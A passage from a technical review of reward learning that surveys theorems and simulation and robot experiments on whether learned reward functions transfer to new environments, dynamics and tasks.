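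Their condition applies to rewards of the form $R(s,a)$ and to experts who randomise in a known way. Write $\Phi$ as a column of numbers, one for each of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies each state's potential to all the actions available there, and let $P$ be the matrix that gives the expected potential after each action. The changes to the reward that an expert's behaviour can't rule out are then all the vectors $(E - \gamma P)\,\Phi$. They form a space with $|\mathcal{S}|$ dimensions, and the space is different for different dynamics. Any two of these spaces share at least one direction, which adds the same constant to every reward and does no harm. If they share nothing else, the two experts together determine the reward up to that constant, and it transfers to any dynamics. For experts with dynamics $P^0$ and $P^1$, the condition is

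$$\operatorname{rank}\left[E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\right] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour object that this requires exact knowledge of both experts' policies, whereas a finite set of demonstrations gives only estimates. In their example, which has two states and two actions, the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the actions do not affect where the agent goes. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, but when $\beta$ is small, both experts are also nearly optimal for the negative of the true reward, so an algorithm working from estimates could return it. A policy trained on that negative reward performs very badly in a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state. Restricting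 the algorithm to state-only rewards would not have helped here either, because both the true reward and its negative depend only on the state.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. Between the two spaces of undetectable changes, the first principal angle is always zero because of the shared constant. The second, $\theta_2$, is zero if the rank condition fails and small if it only just holds. Suppose both experts come within $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of the optimum under the learned reward. Then a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics whatever comes within

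$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of the best possible score under the true reward, where the score includes a bonus for randomness. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and the type of bonus. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse.

This is a strong guarantee in form, but the constants are enormous. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes the factor

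$$|\mathcal{A}|^{2+H} \exp(2RH/\tau_e)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau_e$ is the weight on the bonus. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $R = \tau_e$, this factor alone is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe their conditions as sufficient in the worst case, so the practical message is about direction: experts in more different environments should produce a more transferable reward.

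Their experiment is consistent with this. Two experts crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind, and the wind's strength varied between runs. The researchers then tested the learned reward with a south wind, and again with no wind but with the action labels shifted round. Stronger wind made the two experts' environments more different and improved transfer in both tests.

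Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert in one environment transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. The error grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. Skalse and Abate find no guarantee, however small the change in dynamics. The two results are compatible because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour only allow rewards from a bounded set, which excludes the equivalents of 81 and −79.

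### Choosing where to teach

If the choice of environments matters, a designer could choose them deliberately. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Each piece of feedback is a judgement that one trajectory is at least as good as another, so it rules out some values of the weights $w$.

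Even unlimited feedback in one environment can provably leave the reward's weights ambiguous. Suppose a robot learns in a building where every route crosses the same stretch of wet floor. Comparing those routes can't show how bad wet floor is, no matter how much data the robot gets. Feedback from a building that also has a dry route would resolve the ambiguity. Transfer can also work in only one direction. Larian and colleagues describe two grids where feedback from the first determines the reward well enough for both, but feedback from the second does not.

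Their method first picks the environments that add the most new constraints on the weights, then picks the most informative feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small grids and on 50 layouts of a task where an agent must reach a goal without touching lava, with ten layouts held out in each case. Policies trained on the resulting rewards had zero regret on the held-out grids, whichever type of feedback the teacher gave, and close to zero regret on the held-out lava layouts. Randomly chosen feedback with the same budget led to more regret throughout, even though it came from more environments (for demonstrations in the lava task, an average of 7.1, against 5.5 with their method), so the constraints the environments exposed mattered more than the number of environments.

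The most informative type of feedback depended on how much was available. With only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one implies that the expert's action was better than every alternative along the way. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones.

Zero regret means that the learned reward worked as well as the true reward in layouts not used in training. But this result depends largely on the assumptions. The teacher knew the true reward and the dynamics of all the training layouts, and never made a mistake. In the lava task, people had designed the four features by hand, including distance to the goal and contact with lava, so the algorithm only had to find four weights. A robot that learns from images has to find the features as well. The test layouts also came from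 the same generator as the training layouts.

### Acting on a reward that remains ambiguous

Sometimes nobody can collect more data. Most algorithms then pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to keep the whole set of rewards that fit and choose the policy whose worst-case loss over the set is smallest. For planning in new dynamics $p'$, the rule is

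$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[J^*(r; p') - J^{\pi}(r; p')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, and the bracket is the regret of policy $\pi$ in the new dynamics if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose the gamble's two rewards average 1 at the original odds and each lies between −1 and 3. After the odds change to 0.1 and 0.9, the gamble could be worth anything from −0.6 to 2.6. Taking it could lose up to 1.1 compared with the sure 0.5, and refusing it could lose up to 2.1. To minimise its worst-case loss, an agent that must choose one or the other should gamble, which is right under the true reward. If the agent can randomise, it should gamble about 66% of the time, which limits the worst-case expected loss to about 0.72. An agent that had assumed the rewards were 3 and −1 would have valued the gamble at −0.6 and always refused it.

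The rule also shows when the data are insufficient. In a small simulation of a road with various objects on it, Lazzati and Metelli estimated how much a person prefers one policy to another. The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left every value between −0.62 and 1.02 possible, so they didn't establish which policy the person preferred. The method returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by about 1.64. Their algorithm covers this kind of estimate but not planning under new dynamics, so it is not yet a practical method for transferring rewards to new environments.

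### Small errors and large regret

The results so far assume that the learned reward fits its data perfectly, which a real reward model never does. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a reward model's low average error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret for a policy trained on it.

Suppose an agent can do either its task, which has a true reward of 1 per step, or something strange, which has a true reward of 0. The strange behaviour makes up one step in 1,000 of the reward model's data. The model scores the task correctly but gives the strange behaviour a reward of 10, so its average error on this data is only 0.01. A policy that maximises the model's score does the strange thing on every step and earns no true reward.

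Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret. The less the data cover the behaviour that might go wrong, the lower the error must be. In the example, an average error below 0.001 would be enough, because the model could no longer score the strange behaviour above the task. If that behaviour made up one step in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.000001. In RLHF, developers commonly penalise the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, but this does not remove the problem in general.

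This failure can happen without a new environment, because the policy moves away from the data as it trains. A new environment adds to the problem by making rare situations common. A hand-written formula can also be badly wrong in rare situations, but its accuracy doesn't depend on how often they appeared in a dataset. Later sections describe cases where learned rewards picked up the wrong cue or gave high scores to bad behaviour.

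### What the theorems leave out

The negative theorems prove that a bad reward fits the data, but not that a learning algorithm would choose it. Every algorithm favours some of the rewards that fit over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. In the gamble, an algorithm that favours small numbers would choose 1 and 1, the true reward, instead of 3 and −1. Skalse and Abate discuss how such a bias could help: if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm favours simple rewards, the learned reward may be close to the truth with high probability, provided that the simple rewards that fit the data are all similar enough.

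The bias has to match the task, though. If the true rewards in the gamble were 2 and 0, the same algorithm would still learn rewards of 1 and 1. After the odds changed to 0.1 and 0.9, the gamble's true value would be 0.2, but the agent would take it anyway because the learned rewards would still give it a value of 1.

The positive theorems depend on assumptions about the expert that people don't satisfy. Skalse and Abate show that the noisily rational model still recovers the right ranking of policies when its noise level is wrong, but not when it is wrong in any other way. A model that assumes the expert is perfectly optimal is not robust to any error. Human demonstrators are not noisily rational in exactly the assumed way, so the two-expert guarantee should be weaker for them than for simulated experts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for imperfect experts, but this adds an error term.

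The biggest omission from these theorems is pretraining. Most of them treat the environment as a finite list of states with a separate reward for each, so learning that one broken cup is bad implies nothing about another. A reward model built on a large vision-language model starts with a lot of information about cups, spills and what people usually want. That information could resolve many of the ambiguities correctly before training on any demonstrations, but it could also resolve them consistently wrongly if the model associates success with something that often appears with it in pictures. No theorem here quantifies either possibility, so the evidence for pretrained reward models has to come from experiments.

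## Simulation experiments that compare learned and true rewards

The theorems in the previous section prove that a learned reward can fit its data and still fail in a new environment, but they don't establish how often ordinary algorithms produce such a reward. Researchers can measure this in simulation, where they know the true reward everywhere. They can train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both by the true reward.

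Finn and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They posed the problem of labelled and unlabelled environments and proposed a method for it, semi-supervised skill generalisation (S3G), in which an agent infers the reward from its own earlier successes.

### Learning a reward from earlier successes

S3G first trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the true reward in the labelled environments, with a bonus for randomness so that the policy covers several good ways of doing the task. It then records a set of runs, $D_{\text{RL}}$, from this policy and uses them as the demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, so no human expert is needed.

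The agent then moves to the unlabelled environments and repeats three steps:

1. It runs its current policy and adds the trajectories to a pool, $D_{\text{samp}}$, which also contains the demonstrations.
2. It updates a reward network so that the demonstrations become more probable under the learned reward.
3. It updates the policy to earn more of the learned reward, again with a bonus for randomness.

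The second step uses the maximum-entropy model from the first section. With $N$ demonstrations and $M$ trajectories in the pool, it maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in D_{\text{RL}}} \tilde{R}_\phi(\tau) \;-\; \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\tau \in D_{\text{samp}}} \frac{\exp \tilde{R}_\phi(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{R}_\phi(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along a trajectory $\tau$, $\phi$ are the network's weights, and $q(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the policy that produced it. The first term favours high rewards for the demonstrations. With this term alone, the network could give every trajectory a high reward, so the second term penalises high rewards elsewhere.

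A gradient step on that penalty lowers the reward of each pooled trajectory in proportion to $\exp \tilde{R}_\phi(\tau) / q(\tau)$. Suppose a robot has found two equally probable paths. One pushes against an obstacle and has a learned reward of 2, while the other goes round it and has a learned reward of 0. The update lowers the first path's reward about seven times as much as the second's, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. So if the policy exploits the learned reward in the new environment, the next update reduces the reward for that behaviour, unless the demonstrations also contain it.

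Reward regression lacks this correction, so any errors in its reward for the unlabelled environments remain throughout policy training.

### Results on four tasks

Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated control tasks. In the first, a point robot had to get round an obstacle whose height it could not observe. In the second, a two-link arm had to reach a goal position. The third was the same task, but with the goal shown only in a camera image from the start of the episode. In the fourth, a cheetah-like robot had to jump over a wall in a tenth of normal gravity.

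"Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning" compares S3G with a policy trained in the labelled environments and then frozen, a policy trained in the unlabelled environments on a reward fitted by regression, and an oracle trained in the unlabelled environments on the true reward. It reports success rates across a range of conditions that includes both kinds of environment.

| Task | Change in the unlabelled environments | Frozen policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
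|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Height 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link reacher | Maximum arm mass 100 times as large | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reacher with vision | Wider range of goal positions | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah | Wall of 0.5 metres instead of 0.2 | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the frozen policy on every task, by 14 points on the obstacle task and 23 on each of the others. This is comparison (a) from the first section, so the gain includes the benefit of practising in the new environments. But practice can't explain all of it. Regression had the same amount of practice on three tasks and slightly less on the vision task, yet it did worse than the frozen policy on the obstacle and reacher tasks because it was trained on a poor reward.

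Finn and colleagues write that regression is often more effective than a frozen policy, and they give much the same reason as Russell. Their results only partly support this claim, since regression gained 17 points on the half-cheetah task but lost 36 on the obstacle task.

The comparison between the two learned rewards, (c), is the best controlled of the three. Both methods used the same network design and policy optimiser, and nearly the same number of samples. They differed in how they fitted the reward and whether they used unlabelled experience to improve it. Finn and colleagues report that S3G did better on the obstacle task and both reacher tasks. They don't claim an advantage on the half-cheetah task, where the gap was only 6 points. Because the methods differed in both respects, the experiment doesn't show whether inference or access to unlabelled experience helped. Refitting the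 regressed reward with a few new labels from the unlabelled environments might have closed much of the gap.

### Why the oracle lost twice

S3G beat the oracle on the obstacle and reacher tasks and lost to it on the other two. Citing earlier work by Guo and colleagues on limited agents, Finn and colleagues suggest that S3G won on those two tasks because the inferred reward was better shaped to guide learning than the true one. They add that repeatedly comparing the current policy with good behaviour acts as a kind of curriculum.

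The obstacle result fits this explanation. The oracle succeeded in 36% of cases, while a policy that had never trained with the tall obstacle succeeded in 65%. Extra practice on the correct reward should not lower the success rate unless the training went wrong. Finn and colleagues' optimiser improves local controllers, one for each starting position, and then trains a single network to copy them. Finn and colleagues give distance from a target state as an example of a suitable reward. With such a reward, a tall obstacle can trap a local optimiser much as the wall trapped the two-step planner in the corridor. The demonstrations came from a robot that had already learned to get round a low obstacle, so a reward inferred from them could favour the start of a detour.

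But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of shaping. The oracle had fewer samples from the new environments than S3G on every task: 250 against 300 on the obstacle task, 300 against 900 on the reacher, 650 against 1,300 on the reacher with vision, and 600 against 1,400 on the half-cheetah. On the obstacle task, S3G's 50 extra samples seem unlikely to explain its 43-point lead. On the reacher, having three times as many samples might explain S3G's entire 18-point lead. S3G also benefited from demonstrations that drew on another 200 to 600 samples of experience with the true reward. The oracle started from the same earlier policy only on the half-cheetah task, where it outperformed S3G.

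Finn and colleagues did not quite run the clean comparison (b) that the first section called for. A fairer oracle would have had the same number of samples and the same starting policy as S3G. If that oracle had still done worse than S3G, shaping would be the natural explanation. The results also depend heavily on the obstacle task. Without it, S3G and the oracle have almost the same average success rate, about 90% and 89%.

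The results for the obstacle, plain reacher and half-cheetah tasks also average only three random seeds, and all four tasks used the same optimiser, whose local search may be unusually sensitive to the shape of the reward. The tasks were somewhat harder than the assumption of a single distribution suggests, since the unlabelled walls were taller and some of the arms were far heavier, but each task changed only one thing. Finn and colleagues tested mostly on conditions like those in which S3G had practised, so the results are little evidence of how well it would do in a third, unfamiliar environment.

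S3G also needs a designer to specify a reward, because its demonstrations come from a policy trained on the true reward. The method extends a correct reward to environments where nobody can measure it. If the designer's formula had been wrong in the labelled environments, the agent would have demonstrated the wrong behaviour and inferred a reward that favoured it.

Learned rewards can also beat the true reward when the environment doesn't change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. On some simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the resulting policies scored higher than policies trained on the true reward. These researchers too suggested better shaping as a reason. The result supports the idea that true rewards can be hard to learn from, but it provides no evidence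 about transfer because the policies were trained and tested in the same environment.

### Rewards that only work near the demonstrations

S3G keeps updating its reward in the new environment. Learning a reward once and using it unchanged to train policies elsewhere would take less effort, but it is a harder test because the reward has to be useful for training in environments where nothing corrects it.

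*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that standard maximum-entropy methods often fail this test. In its simplest task, a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations, one from each corner, form an X. The standard methods learned a reward that was high along the X and low everywhere else. A new policy that starts on the X can follow it to the goal, but one that starts between the arms receives uniformly low rewards, which give it little guidance.

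BC-IRL judges a reward by what a policy learns from it. The agent first takes a step of reinforcement learning on the current reward $R_\psi$, which turns its policy parameters $\theta$ into new ones, $\theta'(\psi)$. The method then compares the new policy's actions with the expert's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\left(\pi_{\theta'(\psi)}(s) - a\right)^2\right]$$

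BC-IRL differentiates its imitation loss through the policy update to find how a change in the reward would have changed the learned policy, then adjusts the reward accordingly. This is similar to the optimal reward problem, except that the objective is resemblance to an expert rather than the true return. Because the agent explores as it learns, the reward has to be useful in states the demonstrations never reached. In the point task, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that rose towards the goal from all directions.

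Szot and colleagues then froze each reward and used it to train new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with the reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method from the previous section that tries to separate the task from the shaping. The size of the gap is very uncertain because they used only three seeds and AIRL's result had a standard error of 0.78.

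With longer training on AIRL's reward, the distance fell to 0.08 after 15 million steps. The reward's highest point was only 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL, but the reward around that point did little to guide the policy towards it. A perfect optimiser would have done almost equally well on either reward, so theorems about optimal policies can miss this kind of failure.

Guided cost learning, the algorithm on which Finn and colleagues built S3G, did even worse. The policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal exactly. A new policy trained on the finished reward ended at an average squared distance of 2.07 from the goal, although it started from the same positions. A reward that changes along with a policy only has to correct that policy's current mistakes, so its final version may not be enough to train a new policy. This suggests that S3G's good results may have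 depended on continuing to update the reward, and that its final reward alone might have been much less useful.

### Moving the reward, the policy or both

Szot and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot, which had to move the end of its seven-jointed arm to within 10 centimetres of a goal. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lay in a cube with 20-centimetre sides. The tests used larger cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 centimetres. The original cube covers only about 5% of the largest one. A second set of tests excluded goals inside the original cube.

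The experiments tested three kinds of transfer: training a new policy from scratch on the old reward, using the old policy without further training, and continuing to train the old policy on the old reward. The success rates were as follows.

| Test goals | BC-IRL reward | BC-IRL policy | BC-IRL both | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | AIRL both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider range, 25 cm | 100% | 94% | 100% | 96% | 89% | 92% |
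| Wider range, 40 cm | 100% | 70% | 100% | 94% | 57% | 81% |
| Wider range, 55 cm | 76% | 48% | 80% | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| New region only, 25 cm | 100% | 87% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 5% |
| New region only, 40 cm | 100% | 70% | 100% | 88% | 58% | 17% |
| New region only, 55 cm | 78% | 49% | 76% | 34% | 42% | 21% |

Transferring the reward beat transferring the policy in every test with BC-IRL, but only in the easier tests with AIRL. In the two hardest tests, AIRL's frozen policy did at least as well as a policy trained on its reward (a second set of figures in the paper gives the reward's success rates there as 38% and 32%). So Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies held for BC-IRL but failed for AIRL in the hardest tests, even though both algorithms used the same task and demonstrations.

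Continued training on AIRL's reward could also ruin a working policy. In the easiest test with new goals only, success fell from 74% with the frozen policy to 5% after further training, yet a policy trained from scratch on the same reward succeeded 98% of the time. Szot and colleagues don't explain this. Strangely, the success rate after further training rose as the tests became harder, so there may have been a problem with the optimisation. Even so, an engineer who hopes to improve a deployed policy by training it further on a learned reward should not assume that doing so is harmless.

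BC-IRL's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a version of the point task with an obstacle, new policies trained on its reward had an average squared distance of 0.79 (standard error 0.65), hardly better than the 0.83 for an exact maximum-entropy method. BC-IRL did better on a task with a three-fingered robot hand, where, after learning from a single demonstration, its error was roughly half of AIRL's in all three tests.

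None of the arm or hand experiments included a policy trained on the true reward in the new setting. They therefore show that one learned reward transfers better than another, and that retraining on it beats a frozen policy, but not that it beats a hand-specified reward. Szot and colleagues made that comparison only in the point task with an obstacle, where they wrote two rewards by hand. One paid out only at the goal, and policies trained on it failed to get any closer. The other was

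$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the goal at step $t$. This formula trained better policies than the learned reward, despite the obstacle. It is the shaping term of Ng, Harada and Russell with $\Phi = -d$ and $\gamma = 1$, and writing it down requires knowing where the goal is. The learned reward came between the two, so whether it "beat hand-specified rewards" depends on which formula it has to beat.

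### New controls and new learning algorithms

The experiments so far changed the environment's goals, obstacles or physics, but Zheng, Oh and colleagues changed the agent in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). They looked for rewards that would help new agents learn. This is a version of the optimal reward problem, which they solved by gradient ascent instead of searching through candidates. Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from the output of a reward network. After every few policy updates, the method adjusted the network to increase the true reward the agent would collect over its whole lifetime, which could cover thousands of episodes.

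Unlike the agents, the network could remember earlier episodes. In one task, a small room held three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led a new agent to try A and C in its first episodes and then return to whichever was worth more, while discouraging visits to B throughout. In another task, the agent had to pick up a worthless key before it could open a box. Agents trained on the true reward never learned to open a box, whereas agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

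These agents outperformed agents trained on the true reward in tasks whose object values or goal positions were new to them. However, the reward network had already trained on many lifetimes of the same kind of task, and the agents using the true reward had no such help. A fairer comparison is with methods that carry over the same kind of experience in a policy, and Zheng and colleagues tried two. RL², which uses many tasks to train a policy with memory, did better than the learned reward, while MAML, which trains a policy that can adapt after a few updates, did worse.

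The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues swapped the controls for left and right, and for up and down, in the three-object room. The policies transferred by RL² and MAML both did poorly because they were strongly biased towards the old controls, but new agents could still learn from the old reward. New agents could also learn from it when they had four extra diagonal moves, and when they used Q-learning instead of the algorithm with which the reward had been developed. RL² and MAML could not be used in either of those two cases.

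Zheng and colleagues explain that the learned reward responded to changes in state, not to particular actions, which makes it the kind of reward that was safe in the swapped-controls corridor. They don't argue that a reward is always the best place to store knowledge. An agent can use the knowledge in a policy immediately, but each new agent given only a reward has to learn from the beginning. Storing knowledge in a reward is therefore worth the delay mainly when the old behaviour no longer works.

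Two obstacles make such rewards hard to use in new environments. The network's input includes all the true rewards the agent has received so far, so it can't replace a reward that nobody can measure after deployment. The learned reward also incorporates regularities of its training tasks. In one task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, and the network learned to penalise the agent's current favourite shortly before each swap, which helped the agent adapt quickly. If the swaps stopped, the same penalty would discourage an agent from making the right choice.

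### Shaping for policies that will not retrain

All the transfer experiments above used the learned reward mainly to train a policy in the new environment. Training on a learned reward in the old environment might also produce a policy that performs better when it is moved elsewhere unchanged. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea for cases where a developer can train in one environment and can get scores, but no recordings, from others. For example, a company might run a security-testing agent on a copy of its network and report only how well the agent did.

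Their method, GERS, adds a weighted sum of state and action features $\phi(s,a)$ to the true reward:

$$\hat{r}_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

An evolutionary algorithm searches for the weights $\nu$. In each of up to 100 generations, it proposes 60 sets of weights and trains a policy with each in a single environment with normal physics. It then scores the policies by their true return in 25 validation environments, where the robot's mass and either gravity or floor friction range from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The algorithm uses these scores to propose the next sets of weights, and starts the next generation from the best policy.

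The final test used 100 new environments from the same range. The table compares GERS with two methods that train on the true reward. Ordinary training uses only the normal environment, while domain randomisation uses the normal environment and all 25 validation environments. The figures are average returns over five trials, with standard deviations.

| Task | True reward, one environment | True reward, 26 environments | GERS |
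|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than ordinary training on all four tasks. It also had a higher average than domain randomisation, which trains on the unmodified true reward in more varied environments, on two of the four. Domain randomisation was ahead on the other two, so it did about as well as reward shaping overall, and it took 50 million simulated steps, compared with about 490 million for a full GERS search. Reward shaping would be attractive mainly when the developer can't train in the more varied environments.

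Usaratniwart and colleagues report that none of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for making eight comparisons. This is weaker evidence against GERS than it sounds, because with five trials per method, the smallest p-value their test can produce is about 0.0079, which is above their corrected threshold of 0.00625. They found this minimum value when comparing GERS with ordinary training on the pendulum and hopper tasks, so every GERS trial on those tasks must have beaten every ordinary one. The results on the half-cheetah and ant tasks are less certain because of the spread between trials.

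The policies still did well on most tasks when one of the two physical parameters went beyond the range used in validation, but their performance dropped sharply when both did.

A bigger problem is that the gains may not come from the shaped reward. GERS trains up to 6,000 policies and repeatedly keeps the one with the best validation score. Training is partly random, so even policies trained on the same reward would differ in how well they cope with unusual physics, and selecting among them would raise the test score. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same procedure with the unmodified true reward as a control.

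## Robot experiments: learned rewards on unseen objects, scenes and tasks

In simulation, researchers can compute the true reward at every step, but a real robot usually has only camera images and joint readings, so it can't directly evaluate a formula that uses object positions. In the laboratory, engineers get round this by calibrating positions in advance or having a person score each attempt. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboReward* that real-robot reinforcement learning still typically relies on human scores or on brittle formulas that people tune by trial and error.

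A reward model that scores images could replace both. Many robotics papers compare their learned reward only with other learned rewards, so they don't establish whether such a model would also train better policies than a correct reward formula.

### Recognising success in a new setting

Robot data are expensive to collect, so one early idea was to get variety from videos of people. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network called DVD to judge whether two videos show the same task. Each training example contains a video $d$, a second video $d'$ of the same task and a third video $d^-$ of a different task. The network $R$ outputs a similarity between 0 and 1, and training maximises

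$$\log R(d, d') + \log\left(1 - R(d, d^-)\right)$$

The videos may show people or robots, so the network has to ignore the difference between a hand and a gripper. Someone specifies a new task with one video of a person doing it. The reward is the similarity between that video and the robot's behaviour.

DVD uses its learned reward to plan actions, not to train a policy. The robot samples 100 random action sequences, predicts a video of the result of each, and carries out one of the five that score highest. Chen and colleagues trained the video predictor on random movements in each test environment, so only the reward had to generalise. They also kept the planner the same while changing the videos used to train the reward, which isolates the effect of broader data.

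In simulation, the robot had to close a drawer, turn a tap and push a cup. The test scenes changed the colours, then the camera angle as well, and finally the arrangement of the objects too. Adding human videos to the robot videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average, even when many of the human videos showed unrelated tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tested tasks that were missing from the reward's training data, and a real robot in a new scene:

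| Videos used to train the reward | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new scene | Real robot, new scene and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Robot only | 33% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Robot, and people doing 3 tasks (2 on the real robot) | 42% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Robot, and people doing 6 tasks | 44% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Robot, and people doing 9 tasks | 55% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
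| Robot, and people doing 12 tasks | 46% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

On the real robot, a reward trained only on robot videos did no better than random actions at a familiar task in a new scene. Adding human videos helped, but the best amount differed between simulation and the real robot. With 20 trials, the differences between amounts could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues coded a reward for each simulated task and used it to produce the robot demonstrations, but they didn't include it as a baseline in the experiment. So their results support training rewards on varied data but don't measure how close DVD came to the true reward.

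A reward that generalises is most useful when the policy fails to generalise. Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Learning on the Job*, using industrial insertion, where a robot pushes a connector into its socket. They collected about 70,000 attempts with 50 connectors. Before recording each connector, a person placed the robot in a correct position. The software stored this position, which gave the socket's location, and used it to label each attempt as a success or failure. The team used these data to train a policy and a classifier that recognised success from camera images.

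The robot practised with a new connector without any calibration. It acted on camera images, started up to 20 millimetres from the socket, and received its reward from the classifier. Each policy update used one part new experience to three parts old. Within 200 attempts, or about 50 minutes, the policy performed significantly better than it had before practice.

Nair and colleagues conclude that the reward can generalise to a new connector much more easily than the policy can. This is plausible for insertion, because the reward classifier only has to recognise a finished connection, while the policy has to find the socket and correct millimetre-sized errors. Their conclusion also supports Leike and colleagues' point that further training can fix a policy if the reward model still works.

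However, Nair and colleagues claim this advantage for rewards only on new tasks with a similar structure, and only with a suitable training method of the kind they used. Their method, applied to both networks, pushed one part of each network's internal representation to contain nothing that would identify the connector, and limited how much connector-specific information the other part could carry.

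Comparing the practised policy with the frozen one is comparison (a) from the first section, so the gain includes the benefit of practice. Nair and colleagues also report beating a system that estimated the socket's position from images and then followed a hand-designed control strategy, but that system differed in much more than its reward. A person could also have calibrated the new connectors, so the classifier replaced a reward that people can code, though setting it up takes labour.

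### A better reward or more training scenes?

*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned reward with a coded one and reports a large gain for the learned reward in new scenes. The policy trains inside a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action. A second network reads the instruction and generates a picture of the finished task. The reward combines the current image's similarity to that picture with a bonus when the world model predicts that the task is done. The paper calls this reward unsupervised, but the part that predicts completion learns from recorded completion signals.

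The baseline is a rule-based reward in ManiSkill, a physics simulator that gives the formula exact object positions. Tang and colleagues used ManiSkill to build 80 scenes from 20 objects, two containers and two tables. They trained the world model on recordings from 80% of the scenes and kept the rest for testing. They trained two policies, a small network and OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that turns images and instructions into actions. All the tests took place in ManiSkill, with these success rates:

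| Policy and training | Familiar scenes, average | New scenes: pick and place | New scenes: push | New scenes: pull | New scenes: move to target | New scenes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, imitation only | 47.5% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Small network, coded reward in ManiSkill | 83.8% | 32.1% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 42.9% | 26.5% |
| Small network, learned reward in world model | 84.7% | 74.2% | 87.3% | 51.3% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
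| OpenVLA, imitation only | 64.5% | 47.5% | 84.0% | 12.5% | 24.5% | 42.1% |
| OpenVLA, coded reward in ManiSkill | 93.0% | 54.5% | 93.0% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| OpenVLA, learned reward in world model | 95.0% | 84.1% | 97.5% | 85.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |

In familiar scenes, the learned and coded rewards trained almost equally good policies. In new scenes, the success rate averaged over both policies and all four tasks was 79.3% with the learned reward, nearly double the 41.8% with the coded reward. Tang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 37.5%, which matches the difference in percentage points.

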